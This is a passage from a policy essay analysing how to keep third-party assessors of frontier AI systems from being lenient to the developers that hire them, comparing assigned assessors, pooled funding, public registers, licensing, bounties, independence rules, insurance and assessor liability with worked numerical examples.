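Gujarat adopted only part of the package. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that random assignment and fixed fees began across the state in 2015, after a three-year wait for court approval. By 2019 the regulator's staff were still reviewing the reports themselves, and nobody was repeating measurements at the plants, the step most likely to catch a false reading. The trial never tested this partial version. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, looked into the scheme but changed nothing. Neither had an existing set of auditors to assign, and frontier AI largely lacks one too.

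### The American plan to assign rating agencies

In 2010 the US Senate voted to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing the agency that first rated each security. HousingWire's *dodd bill amendment will assign credit rating agencies deals* reports that the amendment, by Senator Al Franken, passed 64 to 35. It would have set up a board to assign the agency instead.

The plan was much weaker by the time it became law in the Dodd-Frank Act. According to Carrier Management (2013), the law required the SEC to study the idea first and then act as it saw fit to protect investors. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC had to introduce an assignment system unless it found that an alternative would serve investors and the public better.

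The SEC delivered its study in December 2012 without backing any particular system. It worried that issuers could buy extra ratings to publish beside the assigned one, so shopping would continue. It also warned that some agencies might not take part, and that the market might not change much even if most did. The SEC held a discussion with more than 25 experts in May 2013. That July, Franken and his Republican co-sponsor, Roger Wicker, were still urging it to write the rules, according to *Sens. Wicker, Franken Push SEC to Implement Credit Ratings Industry Reform*, from Wicker's office. Issuers still choose the agencies that rate them.

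An AI scheme could address the worry about extra ratings by granting a certificate only on the assigned assessor's verdict. The unsafe system in the earlier example would then have a 20% chance of passing, instead of 49% with three attempts.

Deciding which assessors deserve more work is harder. A board that rewards good performance needs a way to measure it, and assessors may adjust their methods to score well on that measure. They may also copy each other, because an assessor that makes the same mistake as everyone else doesn't stand out.

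### When users order the assessment

Users could order assessments themselves. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) compares ratings ordered by the issuer, by investors and by a planner who maximizes total benefit. In the model, the rating agency chooses how hard to work. More effort makes the rating more accurate, but nobody else can observe that effort.

An issuer that could raise money without a rating won't pay much for one, so the agency puts in less effort than the planner would want. Ratings are more accurate when investors pay, but still less accurate than the planner would choose. If nobody would finance the project without a rating, all three arrangements produce equally accurate ratings. Developer payment may therefore do the most harm when a developer could sell its system without a certificate.

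But investors also order ratings that cost more than they are worth. Suppose a project costs $1 million and returns $1.8 million if it succeeds. Good projects succeed 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, and 95% of projects are good. A perfect rating would let investors avoid the bad projects, which lose $640,000 each on average. Since 5% of projects are bad, the rating is worth 5% of that loss, or $32,000 per project.

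The rating is worth more to an investor than to society. Without one, investors would ask for about $1.3 million back from each successful project to break even, and would lose an average of $740,000 on each bad project. An investor who secretly bought a rating and avoided bad projects would therefore gain about $37,000. The investor would pay $35,000 for the rating, even though society would lose $3,000 as a result. The two values differ because the investor ignores the profit that the firm makes when a bad project happens to succeed.

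User payment also encourages free-riding. In the model, if investors can learn a rating without paying for it, each waits for someone else to buy it, and nobody does. AI users would have the same problem. If 100 hospitals each paid $100,000 to test the same diagnostic system in secret, they would spend $10 million to learn roughly what they could learn from one good assessment. But if the first hospital had to publish its results, the other 99 would have good reason to wait.

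Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model doesn't include rating shopping, and it assumes that the issuer knows no more about its project than anyone else. An AI developer usually knows much more about its system than its customers do. The model is therefore better evidence about how hard assessors work than about whether they favour their clients.

### A common fund for AI assessments

The simplest way to keep an assessor's fee from depending on its verdict is to pay the assessor in advance. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, as Duflo and colleagues mention. This removes the temptation to pass a system in order to collect the current fee, but the assessor still loses next year's fee if the developer leaves.

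*Pooled funding* goes further by having assessed firms pay into one fund, which pays the assessors. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, frontier companies would contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and decide who qualifies. It would also rotate assessors after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

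If the fund kept assigning work to an assessor after a harsh verdict, the assessor would lose no fees by failing a system. This would reduce the part of *G* that comes from fees to almost nothing in the earlier condition for honesty, *dV* ≥ *G*. The developer could still withhold access, but the fund could negotiate access for every qualified assessor at once, so that cutting off any one of them would break the developer's agreement with the fund.

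A voluntary fund would be open to pressure. If six companies each paid $30 million and one left after a harsh verdict, the fund would lose a sixth of its budget. The plan suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial money, which makes it especially important who appoints the people in charge. Under a compulsory levy, companies could not threaten to leave. The Gujarat trial only partly supports a levy, because the researchers raised the money for its pool themselves.

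### Choosing from a short list

In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the two regions, and any of them could measure the same pollutants. *Frontier AI Auditing* named only four specialised private evaluators, and their skills differ. SecureBio, for example, concentrates on biological risks. A lottery among all four could assign the work to an evaluator without the right skills, and limiting it to those with the right skills might leave only one entrant.

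A public agency could match assessors to tasks instead. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes something similar for the design of tests, with nine criteria for finding capable and suitable organisations. But an agency with discretion attracts lobbying. Gujarat's software assigns auditors at random so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's staff have any say. In an AI scheme, an agency could decide which assessors are qualified for each kind of test, then choose among them at random.

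Developers can reasonably object to an assigned assessor on confidentiality grounds, but a right of veto could let them choose their assessor again. Suppose five assessors have false pass rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%. If one is assigned at random, the expected false pass rate is 27%. If the developer can first reject the two strictest, it rises to 40%. The fund or agency should therefore judge these objections itself, and any it upholds should apply to all of the assessor's work, not just that job.

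Yearly lotteries would also be wasteful for frontier models, because an assessor may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such markets. Random assignment would be easier for certified AI agents, since more firms can do the work and the tests are more alike.

### Back-checks on AI assessors

Back-checks should in some ways be easier for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the assessor tested, so a second party can rerun some of the tests on that copy.

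Suppose an assessor reports 50 results and a second party repeats ten of them, chosen at random. If five of the 50 are false, this back-check has a 69% chance of catching at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 20%. If being caught once would cost the assessor all its future profit, a 20% chance is enough to keep it honest about the ordinary client in the earlier example, where the chance of exposure had to be at least 10%. For the dominant client it had to be at least 40%, so the back-check would work only if the assessor had to falsify several results.

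Repeating the same tests can't reveal a hazard that the tests don't cover. Gujarat also had a written limit for each pollutant, so everyone knew what counted as a failure. Where an AI assessment depends on judgement, paying assessors for accuracy could reward them for guessing what the second party will say.

### Government evaluators

A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's fees or repeat business, and its staff can work with classified information. But it depends on politicians for its budget and leadership, as the recent history of the US testing centre shows. The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

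ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November, citing two former government officials, that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In April the centre lost a new director within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

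The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, although there is no known case of an altered finding. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. If the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has interfered, so the lack of published reports is more worrying than the change in who the centre reports to.

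The centre's budget is another problem. At $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, it is hardly enough for the centre to compete with frontier companies for specialists. Under the 0.05% levy, a single company that spent $100 billion would contribute five times that amount.

The planner in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model does better than issuers or investors because it aims for the best total outcome. A real government may also want its own companies to win a technology race, or want to punish a company it dislikes. It could reduce the effect of politics on AI assessments by giving the head of its testing body a fixed term and requiring publication by law. It could also use the testing body mainly for classified work and back-checks on private assessors, so that no verdict depended on the government alone.

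### A public register of assessments

A register could expose assessor shopping without changing who chooses or pays. Before testing, the assessor would record the developer, the system version, the standard, the scope of the tests and who is paying. Afterwards it would add the result. If either side ended the work early, the entry would show when and why. Researchers already register clinical trials in advance for similar reasons.

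Kashyap and Kovrijnykh describe a model by Sangiorgi and Spatt in which investors can't tell whether an issuer hid a low rating before it published a high one. Issuers in that model buy too many ratings, and the published ones are biased upwards. Investors allow for this, so prices remain unbiased, but the buyers of AI systems may not be sophisticated enough to do the same.

The number of attempts can greatly change what a certificate means. Suppose the 800 sound and 200 unsound developers in the earlier market each have up to three attempts, and none changes its system between attempts.

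| Attempt on which the developer passed | Sound developers | Unsound developers | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Second | 38 | 32 | 54% |
| Third | 2 | 26 | 7% |

Without a register, all these developers hold the same certificate, and a buyer can only assume that 89% of them are sound. A register would show the buyer which developers passed only on the third attempt, which is a strong warning. A developer that fixed a fault between attempts deserves more trust than these figures suggest, so the register should also record what changed in the system.

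Ending an evaluation early must count as a result of some kind, or a developer could cancel before the verdict when the tests are going badly. Developers might also relabel a first attempt as "consulting" or "preparation", so the rule would have to cover any testing by an assessor that later certifies the same system, and any testing against the same standard by a different assessor. Internal tests would remain private, so a developer could still practise on a public test until its system passed.

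Companies may object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model. The assessor could file a sealed, dated entry that becomes public when the model is released or after a fixed period, and leave out details that would help an attacker. The fact that an assessment took place, and how it ended, would rarely need to stay secret for long.

Registration would also have to be compulsory for every assessor. Farhi and colleagues found that a demanding certifier that announces its rejections loses applicants to one that keeps them secret.

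A register could even make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient assessor. If it showed that one assessor passed 95% of its clients and another 70%, a developer who wanted an easy pass would know which to choose. Buyers who checked the register could give less weight to the first assessor's certificates. They would also need to consider the quality of each assessor's clients, which partly determines its pass rate.

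### Which routes to leniency remain

Shopping, switching and catering respond differently to each change.

| Change | Shopping | Switching | Catering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the assessor | Stops, if only the assigned verdict counts | Stops | Weaker, but access and side payments still matter |
| The fee doesn't depend on the verdict | Continues | Continues | Weaker only if future work is also secure |
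| A register records every assessment | Continues in public | Continues in public | Continues, though patterns may show over time |
| Back-checks | Continues | Continues | Riskier for the assessor |

Taking the choice of assessor away from the developer does the most to reduce selection for lenient assessors. Paying assessors from a separate fund helps much less if the developer still chooses them. But assigning assessors to developers requires several qualified candidates in each specialty, which frontier AI doesn't yet have. A public register could start sooner because it needs no new assessors and lets developers keep the ones they have. The six companies that promised to hire auditors by 31 December could begin by publishing who they hired, what the auditor will examine and whether the work was finished.

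## Licensing, liability and insurance for assessors

As long as qualified AI assessors are scarce, developers will probably keep choosing their own. Governments can still discourage leniency by revoking a lenient assessor's licence, letting the people it misled sue it, or requiring developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger.

### How a market for private regulators would work

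In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Hadfield and Clark set out a licensing proposal they first released in 2019. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would regulate.

The government first sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, each with its own methods. Every company in the field has to choose and pay one of them, and can switch to another. The government measures the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that doesn't achieve the outcome.

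One of Hadfield and Clark's examples is the risk that AI models help someone make a biological weapon. A panel of experts would license firms that attack models to find their weaknesses. A firm would qualify if its tests gave high confidence that a model could withstand the best known attacks. At first the panel would judge for itself what counts as high confidence, and could add specific measures later.

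Private regulators in this scheme compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because all of them must meet the government's standard to keep their licences. That works only if the government can measure quality. Suppose it can spot a false pass rate above 40% but can't tell 10% from 40%. A regulator that achieves 10% has higher costs and fails more clients than its rivals, but gets no credit from the government for its lower rate. Competition would then push false pass rates up towards 40%.

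*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies to write safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer gets protection from tort liability (the duty to pay damages for harm) when other people misuse its models, but loses it if the developer behaves recklessly or deceitfully.

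The commission can revoke a private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring a developer's violations. All the body's clients then lose their legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Ball intends this to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, since each would have to worry about the other clients' accidents.

The threat of revoking a licence matters most when a lenient body assesses many developers, but it may also be weakest then. If four of the six largest developers used the same lenient body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate. A developer could reasonably conclude that the biggest body was the safest choice. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could limit each regulator's share of the market to preserve competition, which would also help here.

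Fathom, where Ball held a fellowship when the paper came out, promotes a similar voluntary model. The state would set the outcomes with feedback from the public, and independent verification organisations (IVOs) would develop the technical criteria for them. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*, a certificate would create a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had met a heightened standard of care, which a court would accept unless the injured person proved otherwise.

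Fathom has since come to favour compulsory verification for catastrophic risks. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, it keeps the voluntary system for harms to people and property, and concedes that a competitive market suits that system better than the compulsory one.

### From proposals to bills

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, reviewed the state laws in a July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. California's failed SB 813, which Fathom backed, would have let the state attorney general accredit private organisations to set standards, and would have shielded developers that met those standards from tort liability. Connecticut passed a law in the spring of 2026 that creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help developers in court but won't fully shield them. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

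The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make assessment compulsory at two levels. A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows its own safety framework. A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

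A new official in the Commerce Department would license the IVOs. Each applicant would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry.

The bill would make it harder to hide a bad result. An IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would have to describe any limits on what the developer let it see. For the yearly audit, the developer couldn't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer would still choose the IVO, which could lose its next contract after a harsh report.

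These details come from the text introduced in July, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in a House committee. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) counts the revised version among three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

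| Plan | Who must take part | Who approves assessors | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Every company in the regulated field | The government | Permission to operate |
| Ball | Nobody | A government commission | Protection from suits over misuse by others |
| SB 813 (failed) | Nobody | The state attorney general | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot | Nobody | The consumer-protection department | Some help in court |
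| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Very large developers | A Commerce Department official | Compliance with the law |

Some plans don't include licensing. A New York State Senate bill would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year, but its definition of a verifier excludes only the developer's affiliates. Anthropic's position seems to have changed over a few months. Fathom reports that in June 2026 the company published a framework that called for licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers who shop for lenient evaluators. In October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress under which evaluators would need no licence. An evaluator without a licence can lose only its reputation and its clients, and being lenient may help it retain clients.

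### Who gains most from a legal shield

Protecting certified developers from liability can attract careless ones. Suppose a careful developer expects to pay $5 million a year in damages when people misuse its models, and a careless one expects to pay $50 million. A certificate that removes this liability is worth ten times as much to the careless developer.

This is the reverse of Spence's education example, in which the signal worked because it was easier for better workers to obtain. The careless developer could spend tens of millions of dollars on repeated attempts and still profit. It could also afford to pay a lenient assessor far more than the work was worth, which would give the assessor more to gain from keeping it as a client.

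A rebuttable presumption reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If it let developers avoid half their damages, it would be worth $2.5 million to the careful developer and $25 million to the careless one. Excluding reckless developers, as Ball does, helps only when recklessness can be proved in court.

Weil adds that a liability shield gives a developer fewer reasons to take care. An unshielded developer gains from any precaution that prevents more damage than it costs, but a shielded one gains only from those that help it earn the certificate. It might skip a cheap safeguard because no standard mentions it.

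Compulsory assessment avoids the first problem because both careful and careless developers have to take part. A certificate's meaning then depends only on the assessors.

### Can a government police the verifiers?

Weil's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them, which would give IVOs the same reason to be lenient that credit rating agencies had before the 2008 crisis.

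By contrast, Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* says that competition between independent verification organisations drives "a race to the top on evaluations". Fathom also points out that the FRONTIER Act lets the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers the bill's licensing of verifiers to writing detailed technical standards into law, because the standards would soon be out of date.

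Weil replies that policing the verifiers takes the same expertise and independence that governments supposedly lack. If a government had a body that could check the verifiers' technical judgements, it would have much less reason to hire verifiers.

This objection is strong but goes a little too far, because checking a sample of assessments takes less work than doing them all. In the Gujarat trial, engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. A government with 20 experts couldn't replace assessors who employ 200 between them, but it might be able to check their work.

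Hadfield and Clark also argue that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of regulating 1,000 companies itself, and that rival regulators might report each other for cheating. But frontier AI has only about six large developers, so watching five IVOs instead would save a government little. They accept that competition may fail when only two or three companies build a given type of AI.

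They also accept that the scheme can't work if a government is unwilling to regulate, and cite two cases as warnings. No public body formally oversaw the credit rating agencies before 2008, and the law shielded them from liability for their errors. In the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, the aviation regulator's oversight was underfunded, as government inspectors reported repeatedly before the crashes.

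*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. As a separate body, it might be able to pay for technical staff more easily than a government department could. Its independence would still depend on who funded it and who appointed its leaders.

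### What a licensor would have to see

A high pass rate may mean only that an IVO has careful clients, so the licensor needs independent evidence of which systems were unsafe.

Accidents provide such evidence for some products. A government can count crashes involving self-driving cars and compare the clients of different regulators. The FRONTIER Act, however, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Suppose a strict IVO and a lenient IVO have three clients each. Each of the strict IVO's clients has a 0.5% chance a year of causing such a disaster, and each of the lenient IVO's clients has a 2% chance. The chance that no client has caused a disaster after five years is 93% for the strict IVO and 74% for the lenient one, so both would probably keep their licences.

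A licensor could learn more from near misses and smaller incidents. The bill would require developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including theft of a model or loss of control over it. The licensor could check whether an IVO had warned about the weakness behind each one, but it would need to know what the IVO had seen at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made as events happen.

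The best direct way to measure an IVO's false pass rate would be to plant known faults. Suppose the licensor gives an IVO ten test systems with hidden faults and investigates if it passes five or more. An IVO with a false pass rate of 20% would trigger an investigation only 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would trigger one 83% of the time. The IVO might try harder if it knew it was being tested, so the licensor would ideally hide the faults in ordinary work, with the developer's help. A test that the IVO recognised would still show whether it could find the faults, but not whether it would report them when a client was paying.

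The licensor also needs a clear standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest IVOs could disagree widely about both, so the licensor would struggle to prove bad faith if an IVO assumed large benefits to please a client.

Under the bill, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. It could keep the licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule would give IVOs a good reason to report problems, but it may also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, so that readers can't tell which ones matter.

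### Rewards for finding unsafe systems

A government could pay private regulators a bounty for each unsafe system they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a simulation of a regulatory market to argue that this would backfire. The model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which successful strategies spread because others copy them. It assumes that AI companies learn how closely their regulator checks them and adjust their behavior accordingly.

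Companies with a careful regulator therefore learn to be safe, so the regulator finds nothing, collects no bounties and has no reason to keep investing in better tests. Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding every regulator except those the government catches missing unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

Suppose two regulators, one careful and one lax, have 100 clients each. The careful regulator's clients all behave safely. Half of the lax regulator's clients cut corners, and it catches 20 of those 50. With a bounty of $100,000 for each client caught, the lax regulator earns $2 million and the careful one earns nothing.

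Suppose the government pays $100,000 per client but withholds the payment whenever it discovers a miss. If it discovers half of the lax regulator's 30 misses, the careful regulator earns $10 million and the lax one $8.5 million, a difference of $15,000 per client. If careful testing costs over $15,000 more per client than lax testing, being lax is still more profitable. The government would then have to discover more of the misses or impose a larger penalty for each.

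The recommendation therefore has the same problem as licensing, because the government must be able to find what the regulator missed. The assumption that companies learn their regulator's strictness seems realistic for large developers that deal with the same assessor every year, but less so for a small company that buys one certificate.

### Independence rules where experts are few

Independence rules try to remove the reasons for leniency in advance. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. Ball suggests that staff could be required to sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry could be barred from a private body's board, and that the law could cap the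 proportion of staff with industry experience.

A cooling-off period can leave too few assessors when few people have the skills. Suppose 300 people could examine a frontier model, and 200 of them left a frontier developer within the past two years. A two-year ban on all frontier audits would leave 100 people. If the ban covered only their former employers, and the 200 had come equally from six developers, about 267 people could still examine any given developer's models. The narrower rule would remove the most obvious conflicts while excluding far fewer people, although an assessor might still hope for a job at one of the five developers they could audit.

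An auditor who expects to join a developer next year may not want to offend it this year, so it makes sense to require a waiting period between leaving an audit firm and joining a developer. But some experts may refuse to become auditors if the rule keeps them from taking better-paid jobs.

Regulators could also limit how much of an assessor's income comes from one client. This would keep *G* small compared with *V* in the earlier condition for honesty. But an assessor that worked only for six equally large developers would get about 17% of its income from each, so a 15% cap would rule it out. Large accounting and consulting firms could easily meet that cap, while specialists would have to find other work. A 30% cap would allow an assessor to have only four equally large clients, but losing one would still cut its income by a quarter.

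Banning assessors from advising the companies they audit would stop them from judging their own advice, a problem that the White House accord's timetable makes more likely. But small evaluators might lose income they need, and developers might lose their best source of advice. The rule could still let assessors describe the faults they find, as long as they don't design the repairs or charge for them.

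Public disclosure is the least burdensome option. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leaders for independence. Reports on the yearly audit would have to name the people involved and their conflicts of interest. A public register of such conflicts would not take experts away from assessment work. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and if every available assessor has one, the register can't help a buyer find an assessor without one.

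### When the insurer pays for mistakes

Weil would have insurers do the verification. Developers would have to carry liability insurance to compensate people harmed by their systems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could afford to pay claims. The insurer would assess each developer's safety, set the premium and make cover conditional on fixing any problems it found. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO, but they would answer to a company that loses money if they are too lenient.

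Suppose a developer has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. An insurer covering that harm would pay an average of $5 million a year. If a careless evaluator puts the chance at 2%, the insurer may charge about $2 million and lose an average of $3 million a year. An ordinary assessor, which doesn't cover the harm, would keep its fee and its client after making the same mistake.

Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned. He argues that manufacturers can safely pay for its tests today because the people who buy a product are usually those it might hurt. But when an AI model attacks a company that has never used it, the developer's customers may hardly care. Weil also cites the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate the safety of cars.

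An insurer may also have more reason than a developer to pay for safety. In a blog post, the Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours. The owner may ignore that benefit, but a company that insures the whole street gains from every fire that doesn't spread. An insurer that covered several AI developers could similarly gain from research that made all of them safer.

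Insurance can also make developers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Weil's plan therefore needs cost-sharing. If the developer had to pay the first $20 million of any claim, it would still have a reason to prevent accidents.

Developers would choose their insurers, so they could shop for the lowest premium. Suppose the expected cost is $5 million and three insurers estimate it honestly, with errors that have a standard deviation of $1 million. The lowest of the three estimates will average about $4.15 million. Choosing the best of three safety scores has the same effect, but an insurer that underestimates the cost pays for the error, so experienced insurers should learn to add a margin. An assessor doesn't pay when its score is too optimistic.

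### Losses too large to insure

An insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose it has $1 billion, and a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion. The expected annual harm is $10 million plus $100 million, but the insurer's expected loss is $10 million plus only $1 million, because the larger disaster would bankrupt it. The premium would therefore reflect about a tenth of the expected harm. If the developer could eliminate the larger risk for $20 million, its premium would fall by only about $1 million.

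Weil concedes that, for extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore keep public oversight of those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments and make them liable for false ones. He also argues that many precautions, such as better containment of AI agents, reduce both ordinary claims and the chance of a catastrophe. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but a safeguard that matters only in a catastrophe, such as a filter for instructions on making a virus, might not reduce ordinary claims.

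Developers could share the largest losses. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operators of all licensed US nuclear reactors contribute to compensation after an accident at any one of them. If six AI developers had $20 billion each, the victims of an accident caused by one could normally recover no more than $20 billion. With shared liability, up to $120 billion would be available, and each developer would have a reason to watch the others. The company that caused the accident would sometimes pay a little less, which slightly weakens its reason to be careful. For a $100 billion disaster, it would pay about $16.7 billion instead of $20 billion.

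Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory AI disaster insurance programme in which developers pay a fee for each training run according to its risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is easier to measure than safety and hard for a friendly assessor to manipulate. But if the fee depended on computing power alone, careful and careless developers would pay the same for equally large training runs, and the fee would give them no reason to improve their safeguards.

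### Pricing risks without a history

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past claims, which barely exist for AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use, how they govern them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Such an insurer may charge a price meant for average customers and attract the riskiest ones.

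Cyber insurance had the same difficulty and took about 20 years to mature. According to another Institute for Law and AI post, most companies kept attacks secret to protect their reputations. Early policies mainly covered data breaches, because state laws required companies to report them, which gave insurers some data. CSIS adds that the market matured without a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could charge for risk but did little to reduce it. That is a serious problem for Weil's plan, which depends on insurers inspecting their clients.

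Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* relays a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. A law that required insurance would have to say which harms a policy must cover, because otherwise insurers could offer a cheap policy that satisfied the law but excluded the main dangers.

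Weil answers that insurers have never waited for complete data. They covered the first satellite launches and the first nuclear reactors, and charged more where they were unsure. A developer could then lower its premium by being more open. Tests can also provide some of the missing data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* describes how AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, attacks its clients' systems and uses the results to help price risks with little or no history. Such tests measure how often an attack succeeds, but not how often anyone will try it or how much damage it will do.

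The remaining danger is that insurers will compete by charging too little. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing a $200 million claim. A fair premium would be at least $4 million a year for each developer. An insurer that charges $2 million wins all ten clients and collects $100 million over five years. It can expect $200 million in claims in that time, but there is a 36% chance that it will face none. Its managers could earn five years of bonuses before anyone discovered the mistake, and careful insurers might have left the market by then. Solvency rules help only if the official who applies them can tell that the premiums are too low. That takes some knowledge of AI risk, which Weil's plan was meant to leave to the insurers.

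Insurance therefore works best for harms that are common enough to produce claims and small enough for an insurer to pay, such as an AI customer-service agent giving away refunds. It is less suited to a harm as rare and large as an epidemic that a model helped to start.

### Making assessors liable

A court could instead make the assessor pay people who relied on its certificate. This adds a penalty to the earlier condition for honesty. If *L* is the damages an assessor would have to pay after a false pass came to light, honesty is at least as profitable when

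*d*(*V* + *L*) ≥ *G*

For the assessor with a dominant client, damages of $20 million would cut the required chance of exposure from 40% to 8%. For the rare hazard with a 3% chance of exposure, damages would have to be about $63 million.

A small evaluator couldn't pay $63 million. It could buy insurance against such claims, but the insurer would need to judge how careful the evaluator was. The evaluator might also refuse difficult clients, fail sound AI systems as a precaution, or write a certificate so narrow that nobody could rely on it. Specialist non-profits would be most at risk because a single lawsuit could close them, while a large consulting firm could pay and stay in business.

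Liability also requires someone to prove that the assessor did poor work. An assessor who is liable only for negligence therefore has a reason to follow accepted practice, which may be a complete defence even when that practice is lax. An insurer has to pay a valid claim against its client even if its own assessment was reasonable, so it has a reason to look for dangers that a normal assessment would miss.

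People harmed by a certified AI system often did not rely on its certificate. A hospital that bought the system could show that it had read the certificate, but the victim of a cyberattack by someone else's AI agent probably never knew that one existed. If the law protected only people who relied on the certificate, the assessor would owe this victim nothing.

An assessor's liability matters most when its certificate shields the developer from lawsuits. If neither the developer nor the lenient assessor can be sued, the victim bears the whole loss and neither company has a financial reason to prevent further losses. A legislature that offered developers this shield could let victims sue the assessor if the certificate resulted from a negligent assessment. The assessor would then need enough insurance to pay them, and its fee would rise to cover the premium.
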